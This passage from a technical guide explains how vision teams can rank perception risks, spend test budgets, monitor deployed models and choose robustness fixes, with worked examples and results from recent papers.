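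It makes sense for a vision team to use coarse ratings to remove conditions that are clearly minor, then estimate the expected loss for the rest. If the uncertainty is large, the team can group the results again. On the building site, the estimates support little more than ranking night noise and glare above dirty lens and fog. Grouping after estimating is better than choosing classes at the start because the team can see how large the differences are and which input would change the order.

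### Averages and worst cases

Expected loss is an average, so it suits weather better than attacks. Schwerdtner and colleagues contrast it with a measure that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018. That measure takes the largest loss that any perturbation causes for each image, then averages those losses over all images.

Suppose a shadow can fall in 100 equally likely positions, and the detector misses a person in only one of them. If a miss has a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.01 and the worst-case loss is 1. The average is the right measure for ordinary shadows, because nobody chooses where they fall. The worst case is more realistic when someone can find that position and cast the shadow there on purpose.

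A worst-case rule is much less useful for ranking a whole list. All four conditions on the building site could lead to a death, so they would tie. The rule also ignores probability, so a fatal accident with a one-in-a-billion chance would outrank a serious injury that happens every month.

Averages, by contrast, can understate the importance of a failure that could be catastrophic. Suppose a dirty lens causes about one minor injury a year, with a harm of 1. A frozen video feed has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sending the vehicle into a fuel tank and causing an explosion, with a harm of 1,000. Both have an expected loss of 1 a year. Over ten years, the operator should expect about ten minor injuries and has a 99% chance of avoiding the explosion. But the operator could recover from the injuries, while the explosion might kill several people and close the site. A company with 1,000 such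 sites should expect about one explosion a year.

One way to deal with this is to set limits before ranking by expected loss. Krisper recommends drawing a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability that losses will exceed any given amount, and comparing it with the risk the organisation is willing to accept. Suppose the operator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of harm greater than 100. The frozen feed exceeds this limit tenfold, so it goes to the top of the list even though its expected loss is no larger than the dirty lens's. If its probability were 1 in a million, it would meet the limit, and its expected loss of 0.001 would put it near the bottom.

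Such small probabilities are difficult to estimate. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 30,000 years of accident-free operation, totalled across all its sites, to show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Estimating each step that leads to the accident is more practical. Suppose the feed freezes ten times a year, the monitoring software misses one freeze in 100, and the vehicle is heading for the tank one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year. This assumes that the steps are independent. If the same computer fault freezes the feed and disables the monitoring software, the true probability could be up to 100 times higher.

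## How should a limited test budget be spent?

A ranking by expected loss shows a team where most of the harm probably is, but not what to test next, because a test is useful only if its result could change what the team does.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much a result can be expected to improve a decision. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a paper on decision-making, similarly defines the value of an observation as how much expected loss falls when the decision-maker can use it.

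Suppose a camera-guided forklift works in a sunny loading bay and a cold store. Glare in the bay will cost the operator between £100,000 and £140,000 over the forklift's life. Condensation on the lens has a 40% chance of costing £90,000 and a 60% chance of costing £10,000, for an average of £42,000. Repairing either problem costs £50,000 and removes the whole loss from that problem.

Another test of glare is worth nothing, because the team should pay for that repair wherever the true loss lies in the range. Without a test of condensation, the team should not pay for the £50,000 repair, because the expected loss is only £42,000. With a perfect test, the team would pay for the repair in 40% of cases and accept a loss of £10,000 in the rest, for an average of £26,000. This is £16,000 less than the expected loss without a test, so the test is worth up to that amount, even though condensation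 is the smaller risk.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one were right 80% of the time, the average cost would be £34,000, so the test would be worth £8,000. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a bad result would raise the expected loss only to £50,000, the cost of the repair.

A test can also do harm if the team accepts the result without question. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* describes a car that sees a lorry brake and changes lane without considering what the lorry may be hiding. Similarly, a team that trusts an overly harsh fog simulator may spend its repair money on a minor problem.

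*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) applies the same idea to single images by testing whether more detailed analysis changes what a car does. With one planner, using this analysis in all 1,440 test situations removed 9.8% of the safety loss. Using it only in the best-chosen 20% would have removed 14.7%, because the extra detail sometimes led to a worse plan.

Few teams can state the probabilities as precisely as in the forklift example, but before each test they can write down which result would change their plans and roughly how likely it is. If nobody can name such a result, the money should go elsewhere. For the building-site vehicle, this approach favours measuring night noise again before testing fog, because a small error in the night-noise figure could change the order.

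### Three stages of testing

Simulated tests are cheap and physical trials are expensive, so it makes sense to use the first to choose the second:

1. Test each condition alone, in simulation or on stored images, at one or two realistic intensities.
2. Combine the conditions that mattered.
3. Run physical trials of the conditions and combinations that could still change a decision.

Forty conditions make 780 possible pairs, but only 28 pairs remain if eight conditions advance past the first stage. The team should choose which conditions advance by using the upper end of the range for each estimated loss, so that it doesn't discard a serious condition because of one lucky result. Conditions that nobody can simulate, such as some camera faults, should go straight to physical tests.

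In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure for simulated robot arms that act on camera images and written instructions. They began with 11 factors, including the camera, the lighting and errors in the robot's movements, and tested 268 settings one at a time. To save time, they used only two of their 12 models and 18 of 270 scenes, chosen to include easy, medium and hard ones. This still made 4,824 tasks for each model.

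When diffuse light changed, average performance stayed at or above 91.7% of normal. It fell to as little as 64.2% when the image was shifted, 30.4% when the robot's movements had errors, and 13.6% when the starting position changed. A team with these results could reasonably leave diffuse light out of the second stage.

Eleven factors can form 2,047 combinations, even with one setting each. Xiao and colleagues sorted the factors into three groups (visual, spatial and control) and tested all seven combinations of groups, using the most harmful factor from each group. They kept three of the seven and built 15 more detailed candidates by adding factors one at a time. They stopped adding factors when both models scored zero, because the scores could not fall further.

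They then chose the candidates with the highest harmonic mean of the two models' performance losses, which favours combinations that harm both models. The harmonic mean is 18% if a combination removes 90% of one model's performance and 10% of the other's, but 50% if it removes half of each. The ordinary average is 50% in both cases. A team with only one model can use that model's loss.

The three final combinations had two, four and eight factors. Across all 12 models, they reduced performance to 16.5%, 8.5% and 2.9% of normal, respectively. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a decline from one group of factors to three, but the number of factors also rose, so the results don't show whether the number of groups or the number of factors mattered more.

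The procedure needs two changes before a vision team can use it. It selects the most harmful combinations regardless of how often they occur, so the team should weight the results by how often each combination occurs. The team should also screen its own model, because a combination that badly affects some models may affect another less. X-VLA, one of the 12 models, kept 52.4% of its performance under the two-factor combination, which was chosen because it badly affected two other models.

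Screening conditions one at a time can also miss those that cause trouble only in combination. A camera may take sharp pictures when it vibrates in daylight, because the exposure is short, or when it is still at night, but it will produce blur when it vibrates at night. The team should therefore test pairs of conditions with a plausible physical link, plus a few random pairs, even if neither condition did much harm alone.

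### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

Combinations of three or more conditions soon become too numerous to test. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) predict the results for these combinations from tests that make only one or two changes to the image.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly when they are blurred, 80% when they are darkened and 70% when they are enlarged. If the three effects are independent, it should classify 72% correctly with blur and darkness (0.9 × 0.8), and 50.4% with all three. The tester can measure the pairs to check whether the effects are independent and, if they are, multiply to predict the results for triples.

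Multiplying a model's scores under two separate changes to estimate its score under both assumes that the model is nearly perfect on unaltered images. If a model scores 82% on unaltered images and neither change has any effect, this method gives 67% instead of the correct 82%. Multiplying the shares of the original score that remain after each change avoids the error.

Changes often interact, so TestifAI normally uses a random forest instead. This is a set of decision trees, here 100, that each predict a test result through a series of checks, such as whether the blur is above level 2. TestifAI trains the forest on the tests with one or two changes, then combines the trees' predictions to predict the results of the rest.

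Three changes at five levels each give 216 tests, including the one with no changes. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with two changes or fewer and predicts the other 125, a saving of 58%. It also stops a test early if the score barely differs between consecutive batches of 100 images. Stopping early raised the saving to between 62 and 83% on four vision tasks, but didn't help on a language task. With four changes, only 171 of the 1,296 tests have two changes or fewer.

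Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% when they average the predictions over many combinations. Accuracy is hardest to predict when all three changes are at level 3 or above, and the average for those combinations had a larger error of up to 10.9 points, depending on the task.

Single predictions are less reliable. The forest's estimates were within 10 points of the truth for more than 90% of the 216 tests, but that figure includes the tests it was trained on. If all the larger errors were among the 125 tests it was not trained on, as many as 17% of those estimates could be wrong by more than 10 points. The predictions are therefore better for choosing which combinations to run than for approving a system.

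The early-stopping rule can also end a test too soon, because a few batches can agree by chance. At 80% accuracy, the score from a batch of 100 images has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

For the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, a team could run only the single conditions and pairs, and predict the triples, which would take about 30 days to run. The published accuracy may not hold for so many corruptions, since Arif and colleagues used at most four at once. They recommend still running a few triples if the changes might interact in ways that pairs don't reveal. The method doesn't work for attacks that calculate a separate change for every image, because these have no fixed set of levels to combine.

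### Choosing images for physical trials

Physical trials also require choosing scenes or images. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap simulated corruptions could show which images were most likely to fail when rephotographed from a screen or print.

One study used 44 image classifiers and 500 images. For each classifier, the researchers kept the images it classified correctly and made 18 corrupted copies of each, using nine types of corruption at two levels. They then averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class over the 18 copies. The images with the lowest averages were the ones to photograph first.

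The table shows the share of all failures that a tester would find by photographing only the riskiest 20% of images. A tester who photographed a random 20% would find about 20% of the failures.

| How the tester chooses the images | Mild screen photographs | Mild printed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability on corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |
| Classifier's confidence in the original image | 58% | 36% |
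| Average probability after 18 ordinary changes, such as shifts in geometry | 60% | 37% |

The corrupted copies provide information specific to each image. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking fell to only slightly better than chance. The copies also add little work compared with photography. For 500 images, the tester has to run the classifier 9,000 more times, although the study's 20% budget doesn't include these runs.

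"Mild" covers conditions in which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy, so it includes some fairly poor photographs. Under the most extreme printing and camera conditions, the ranking was almost no better than chance. Most images failed under those conditions anyway, so choosing carefully made little difference.

Wei and colleagues first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it, which can inflate the results, but the method kept its advantage when they swapped the two halves of their data. The study covers only classifiers and photographs of existing pictures. A team with a pedestrian detector could use the same idea to choose which scenes to stage on a test track, but it should include some random scenes to check that the ranking works.

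### Rare failures

Testing difficult cases finds failures faster, but it makes the system look worse than it is. If the system would fail on 100 of 1,000 images, and the riskiest 200 contain 67 of those failures, the failure rate is 33.5% in the selected images but 10% overall.

The gap can be far larger when a program searches for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). In each run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the testers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared random errors with two adaptive searches, which use earlier results to choose later runs.

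Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose the errors. The program loses points for runs without a collision, and for errors that are unlikely to occur. Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random errors and keeps the 30% of runs in which the vehicles came closest. It trains a generator to produce similar errors, then repeats the process. After training, the three methods gave these results:

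| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Applied to the random runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision rate for this scenario and these errors. The rates of 94.6% and 3.1% measure how well the searches worked, not how often the truck would crash.

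A search that uses less of the test budget may find less useful failures. Adaptive stress testing used less, but it tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly, while diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more likely ones. A team should therefore compare methods by how much of the budget they use to find each new and plausible kind of failure. It should also check whether the system could have avoided each collision, since four of the nine that diffusion-based sampling found were physically unavoidable.

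Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals for searches for failures: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A list of collisions is enough for the first goal, but estimating the probability requires correcting for how the tester chose the cases.

### Correcting for deliberately hard cases

Importance sampling means testing some cases more often than they occur in use, then giving each result a weight to compensate:

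weight = probability of the case in use / probability that the tester chose it

Suppose 1% of the images a system receives in use are foggy, but the team makes half of its 1,000 test images foggy. The system fails on 100 of the 500 foggy images and 5 of the 500 clear ones. The uncorrected failure rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%.

Each foggy result gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each clear result gets 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted number of failures is 100 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98 = 11.9, so the estimated failure rate in use is 1.19%. The team still learns about fog from 500 images instead of about ten.

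Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs most when failures are very rare. A team would need about a million random runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that importance sampling can reduce this number, but gives a correct estimate only if the tester has some chance of choosing every kind of case that can fail. For example, if the team never tests at dusk, reweighting the other results cannot account for the failures that happen then.

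An adaptive search easily misses groups of failures, because it spends more and more of its runs near the failures it has already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate groups of failures, where a search could overlook the third and give a biased estimate. A team might mistake that estimate for evidence of safety.

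One protection is to draw some test cases from normal operation. If 10% come from normal operation and 90% from the search, no weight can exceed 10, because the tester chooses every case at least a tenth as often as it occurs in normal operation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture. Its method first searches for where failures are likely, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often they occur. Separating these steps also lets the tester know the probability of choosing each case, which can be hard to calculate while the search is still changing.

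The corrected rate is only as accurate as the probabilities in the formula. Warner and colleagues deliberately assumed the largest position errors that a safety requirement would allow, so even a corrected collision rate would describe a truck with barely acceptable sensors. The correction usually can't work for attacks, because nobody knows how often an attacker will choose each case. A search for the most damaging attack is still useful, as long as the team doesn't report the search's success rate as the probability of an attack.

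### When to stop

A team can stop testing a condition when every plausible value of the performance drop leads to the same decision. Suppose a repair is worthwhile if the drop exceeds 5 points. If the 95% interval runs from 7 to 11, testing more images will make the estimate more precise but won't change the decision. If it runs from 3 to 7, more testing could change the decision, and the team should continue if that possible improvement is worth more than the cost of the next batch of images.

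The team shouldn't check an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stop as soon as the answer looks clear. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false result rises from 5% to about 14%. It can instead fix the number of images in advance or use an interval designed for repeated checks.

A search for new kinds of failure needs a different rule. If the last 60 failures, drawn at random from normal operation, were all of known kinds, then by the rule of three, unknown kinds probably make up less than about 5% of failures. This calculation would be wrong for failures from an adaptive search, which could find 60 collisions of one kind because the search had narrowed to that kind.

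If the money runs out while an untested condition could still make the system unsafe, the team should restrict operation in that condition. For example, a delivery robot that nobody has tested on ice can stay indoors in freezing weather. Keeping part of the budget for the months after launch is also sensible, because the ranking will go out of date.

### What should reopen the ranking

| Event | What may have changed | What to do first |
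|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any of the performance drops | Repeat the cheap tests of single conditions |
| New camera or mounting | The images, and how the camera can fail | Repeat camera-fault tests and a few physical trials |
| New site | Exposure, surroundings and consequences | Update the weights and test conditions that the old site lacked |
| New published attack | Attack feasibility | Rate the attack again and try it on the whole system |
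| Alarm from monitoring | Something the team may not have listed | Find the cause and add it to the list |

The first four events are easy to notice. Monitoring is for changes that nobody announces, such as a lens that slowly gets scratched. A simple monitor that raises an alarm whenever the images change would also raise one for many harmless changes. For example, warehouse staff might get new uniforms that the detector handles just as well.

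Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose an alarm that depends on the model's errors instead. It works in four steps:

1. Before launch, choose how much extra error is tolerable and calculate an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. During use, obtain the correct answers for some of the images and record the model's errors.
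3. After each new answer or batch, calculate a lower bound on the error rate in use.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

Suppose the upper bound on the error rate before launch is 5% and the team tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The alarm sounds when the lower bound on the current error rate passes 10%. The bounds remain valid however often the team checks them, so the team can limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm to, say, 1%.

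Somebody has to provide the correct answers for a sample of images, though the answers can arrive late. The sample should be random, because the error rate will look much too high if staff check only the images that drew complaints.

An overall error rate can stay within the tolerance even when the system has a serious problem in a rare condition. The team can run a separate monitor for each important condition and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the monitors. It can also weight errors by the harm they could cause, because the method works with any loss measure with a fixed maximum.

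A long period without trouble can also delay the alarm if the monitor averages errors since launch. Suppose the error rate is 4% for the first 10,000 checked images and then jumps to 20%. The average won't reach 10% until the team has checked another 6,000 images, and the alarm will come even later. Starting a new monitor every month would detect the change sooner. But if each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of a year's twelve monitors gives one could be as high as 12%.

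## Which weaknesses should be countered first?

A team gets the most from its repair budget by starting with the fixes that avoid the most expected loss per unit of cost. For the building-site vehicle, the largest risk was night noise, followed by glare, a dirty lens and fog. Suppose the team is considering three fixes, with these illustrative costs and savings:

| Fix | Expected loss now | Loss avoided | Cost | Loss avoided per £1,000 |
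|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular lens cleaning | 2.4 | 1.92 | £200 | 9.6 |
| Lens shade against glare | 7.2 | 3.6 | £1,000 | 3.6 |
| Retraining for night noise | 12.0 | 3.0 | £3,000 | 1.0 |

Cleaning comes first, although dirt is only the third-largest risk, because it removes 80% of the loss from dirt for very little money. Retraining comes last because it removes only a quarter of the loss from night noise and costs 15 times as much as cleaning. The costs should cover the same period for every fix, since a shade is bought once but the lens needs repeated cleaning.

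This order is more certain than the order of the risks. The loss from night noise could be from 1.5 to 22.5, but even at 22.5, retraining that removed a quarter of it would save only 1.9 per £1,000. Retraining would have to remove 90% of the estimated loss to match the shade. The team can therefore buy the cleaning and the shade without waiting for another night test.

The ratio can mislead when the budget is small. With £1,000, a team that starts with cleaning can't afford the shade and saves 1.92, whereas the shade alone would save 3.6. When there are only a few possible fixes, comparing every combination that fits the budget is safer. A condition that exceeds the operator's limit for rare disasters also needs action whatever its ratio.

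### What each kind of fix changes

The expected loss depends on the performance drop, the exposure and the consequence, and a fix can reduce any of them.

| What the fix reduces | Examples | Effect on the site vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | New training data, augmentation, a different pretrained model | Retraining cuts the extra misses in night noise from 2 points to 1.5 |
| Exposure | Cleaning, shading, a narrower operating domain | Parking the vehicle in fog removes the whole loss of 1.6, but stops work |
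| Consequence | A second sensor, a warning, a safe stop, a lower speed | Driving at the daytime speed at night halves the loss from night noise |

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as noisy or rotated ones. Slowing down at night would save 6.0, twice as much as retraining, and would be the best value for money if the slower work cost less than £625.

Some ways of reducing the drop require much more computing and testing than others. Wang and colleagues point out that methods that search for damaging alterations during training need a lot of computing. Test-time augmentation, which runs the model on several altered copies of each new image and combines the answers, may be too slow for driving because it adds work to every frame. Retraining also requires another round of tests, but cleaning the lens does not, because it leaves the model unchanged.

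A warning reduces the consequence only if it comes in time, which it often did not in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

### Why fixes can't be scored one condition at a time

Some fixes help in several conditions. Suppose a thermal camera costs £4,000 and would catch half of the misses that still get past the fallback in each condition. On glare alone, it catches 0.9 misses per £1,000 and looks worse than retraining. Over all four conditions, it catches 11.6 misses, or 2.9 per £1,000, and is well ahead.

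Savings also overlap. If the team has already bought the cleaning and the shade, the thermal camera has less loss left to remove, so it saves 8.84 instead of 11.6. Once the thermal camera is in place, retraining saves 1.5 instead of 3.0. The team should therefore recalculate the remaining savings after each choice.

The most serious complication is that a fix for one condition can worsen performance in another. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reported that two common training methods made classifiers significantly worse in severe fog and at low contrast. One method adds random noise to the training images. The other, adversarial training, uses images that an attack program has altered to cause errors.

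Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The table gives some of their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The figure for each corruption is an average over five intensities. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image transformations that a program selected.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Added noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
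|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

A team that looked only at the average would count the added noise as a success, although accuracy in fog fell by 18 points.

Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Fine patterns carry texture and sharp edges, while broad ones carry gradual changes in brightness. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect the fine patterns, and fog and low contrast mostly affect the broad ones. Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images and found that both treatments had made the models more robust to fine patterns but less robust to the broadest. The models had apparently learned to rely less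 on fine detail and more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

This explanation doesn't give a team a way to improve accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on random patterns with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since AutoAugment improved accuracy under every corruption except pixelation, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes.

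If retraining the site vehicle for night noise also adds 18 points to its miss rate in fog, the loss from fog rises from 1.6 to 2.3 and the net saving falls from 3.0 to 2.3. In a November with fog in 10% of encounters, the loss from fog would rise by 7.2, and the retraining would do more harm than good.

### Augmentation helps most with what it resembles

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that variety helps because it raises the chance that some training images resemble the corruption. They trained classifiers with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations, then measured how close each combination came to each corruption at its nearest point. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, closer matches were associated with lower error rates (rank correlation above 0.6).

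Training images can resemble a type of corruption in unexpected ways. Classifiers trained on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves became more robust to motion blur, because the overlaid copies look like a blur, even though none of the training images had motion blur.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second test set from ten corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strength so that an ordinary model did about equally badly on both sets. Two kinds of augmentation that had looked equally good now gave different results:

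| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (several transformed copies, mixed) | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage on the dissimilar corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half.

Researchers who compare methods avoid training on the test corruptions, but a team that expects fog has good reason to train on it. Mintun and colleagues found that only a small share of the training images needs to resemble a corruption to improve robustness to it, and that adding unrelated transformations usually does little harm. The team shouldn't treat an improvement in fog as evidence about conditions it didn't anticipate, so it also needs to test on a few corruptions that it keeps out of training.

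Resemblance is probably not the whole explanation, because a fix that leaves the training images unchanged can show the same gap. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that a network's first layers cope best with corruptions early in training, so they stopped updating those layers early. For MobileNetV2, a small network, this lowered the mean corruption error by 3.0 points on the standard corruptions but by only 0.5 on the dissimilar ones. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.4 points.

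### Do large pretrained models behave the same way?

Many teams now take a model that another organisation has trained on a large collection of images and fine-tune it, or adjust it using their own images. Recent results for such models confirm that improvements transfer poorly, but give less reason to expect harm.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Google classifier on 10,000 blurred images. Despite the title, the training used ordinary blur and noise, not adversarial attacks. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, while accuracy on noisy and unaltered images barely changed.

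That is better than the 2019 trade-off, but the tests did not include fog or low contrast, where the harm appeared in 2019. They also used only 1,000 images. If fine-tuning changed 10% of the answers, half for better and half for worse, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would extend about 2 points either way, so the tests could have missed a small loss.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINOv2 family under nine common image edits. These models turn an image into an embedding, which a classifier can use. The table shows how many percentage points of ImageNet accuracy two such classifiers lost.

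| Edit | Classifier using CLIP | Classifier using DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Low contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The classifiers differ in size, training and underlying model, so the table doesn't show which of these differences made the second one more robust. A larger model isn't always more robust. Judged by how much the edits moved the embeddings, the larger DINOv2 model was more robust than the smaller one, but the larger CLIP models were generally less robust. Wang and colleagues also conclude that robustness does not necessarily increase with the size of the model or its training data. Newer models may still be worth trying, as *DINOv3* (2025) claims the best results on ImageNet-C among the models it compares.

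As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned one CLIP model on 20,000 unlabelled images. They trained it to bring the embedding of a compressed image close to that of the original, and to keep the embedding of an unaltered image close to the one the old model produced. A weight, λ, sets the importance of the second aim. They measured stability by the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions of an image, so a smaller radius means a more stable model.

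| λ | Radius under compression | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

With λ at 0, the model was extremely stable but useless, presumably because it gave nearly every image the same embedding. With λ at 1, it became more stable and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. The fix looks promising, but Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate the fine-tuned model was on compressed images, or whether it got better or worse under the other eight edits. A team would need both results before adopting it.

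Other recent work on training shows that different fixes have different side effects. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) still describes added noise as helping mainly with fine-grained corruptions. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports that adding noise to AugMix lowered the average corruption error from 62.4% to 60.8%, so noise can help as part of a varied mixture. But the average can improve while performance in fog gets worse, as happened in 2019.

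Training a detector for fog can make it less accurate in clear weather. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained for fog did better at every fog level, by 32 points of mAP@50:95 in moderate fog, but its clear-sky score fell by roughly 5 points (about 9.1%), to 51.5%. If all fog were moderate and a point mattered equally in any weather, this training would be worthwhile only where fog is present more than about 14% of the time. In heavy fog the fog-trained detector still scored only 9.3%, so keeping the system out of heavy fog may be the better fix.

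### What adversarial training costs and covers

In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 87.3%. A nine-point loss in ordinary conditions can outweigh the benefits. Suppose 55% of the site vehicle's encounters happen in ordinary daylight, and the fallback catches none of the misses. Each extra percentage point of misses then adds 5.5 to the expected loss, so nine points would add 49.5, compared with 23.2 for the four listed conditions combined.

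Adversarial training lowered one network's accuracy on small photographs by nine points, but that result is too old to use for planning today. Pretrained models may lose more or less. A team considering adversarial training should measure the loss on its own model and images.

Priorities should also depend on which attacks the training covers. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, distinguish attackers who have full access to the model, those who build a substitute and attack that, and those who see only the outputs. Defences range from detecting altered images to mathematical guarantees, and each relies on assumptions about the attack. Adversarial training commonly uses small changes spread over the whole image. Printed patches, which they list among the most widely used physical attacks, make a large change in a small area, so success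 against small, spread-out changes is weak evidence of protection against patches.

The 2019 results illustrate how a defence can fail against an attack its designers did not expect. Some researchers had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it removes the fine detail where many attacks seemed to operate. But Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary model was vulnerable to nearly all wave patterns, so an attacker could use broader ones. After adversarial training, the attacks that still worked had shifted towards broad patterns. These experiments are a good reason to test a defence with attacks that weren't used in its training, though they don't show how often current defences fail.

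Fixes that work regardless of the attacker's method are often better to make first. Blocking access to the image stream stops every digital attack that needs that access, however the attacker calculates the changes. A second sensor may help against printed objects if the same object can't fool both sensors.

### How to confirm that a fix worked

A fix has worked if the total expected loss falls, which a higher score in the target condition can't show by itself. A sensible procedure has five steps:

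1. Before making the change, write down the expected saving and how much worse each other condition may get.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same images. Include unaltered images, the target condition at several intensities, the other conditions on the list, and some corruptions that nobody used in training.
3. Put the new results into the loss formula and compare the totals.
4. Repeat the most important tests on real images with the complete system.
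5. Release the change to a few vehicles first, and keep the old version ready.

How much worsening is allowed in a condition should depend on how much each point matters there. For the site vehicle, a point matters far more in ordinary daylight than in fog, and an increase of 0.55 points in daylight would cancel the benefit of 3.0 from retraining.

Finding no significant difference on a small test set doesn't rule out such an increase. Suppose the new model changes 2% of the answers on daylight images, half for better and half for worse. The team would need more than 2,500 independent images to get a 95% confidence interval of ±0.55 percentage points.

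After every change to the model, the team should also remeasure the share of misses that the fallback catches. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes that models often remain highly confident in their wrong answers on corrupted images. If a warning depends on low confidence, retraining that makes the model more confident could reduce misses but also prevent the warning from appearing for those that remain.

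Physical fixes can also shift risk elsewhere. A shade can cut off part of the view or collect dirt, a rough cloth can scratch the lens, and a vehicle that stops too readily can block an access road. The estimated saving assumes that the share of encounters with a dirty lens falls from 10% to 2%, which depends on somebody doing the cleaning. The team can check this share in a random sample of frames.
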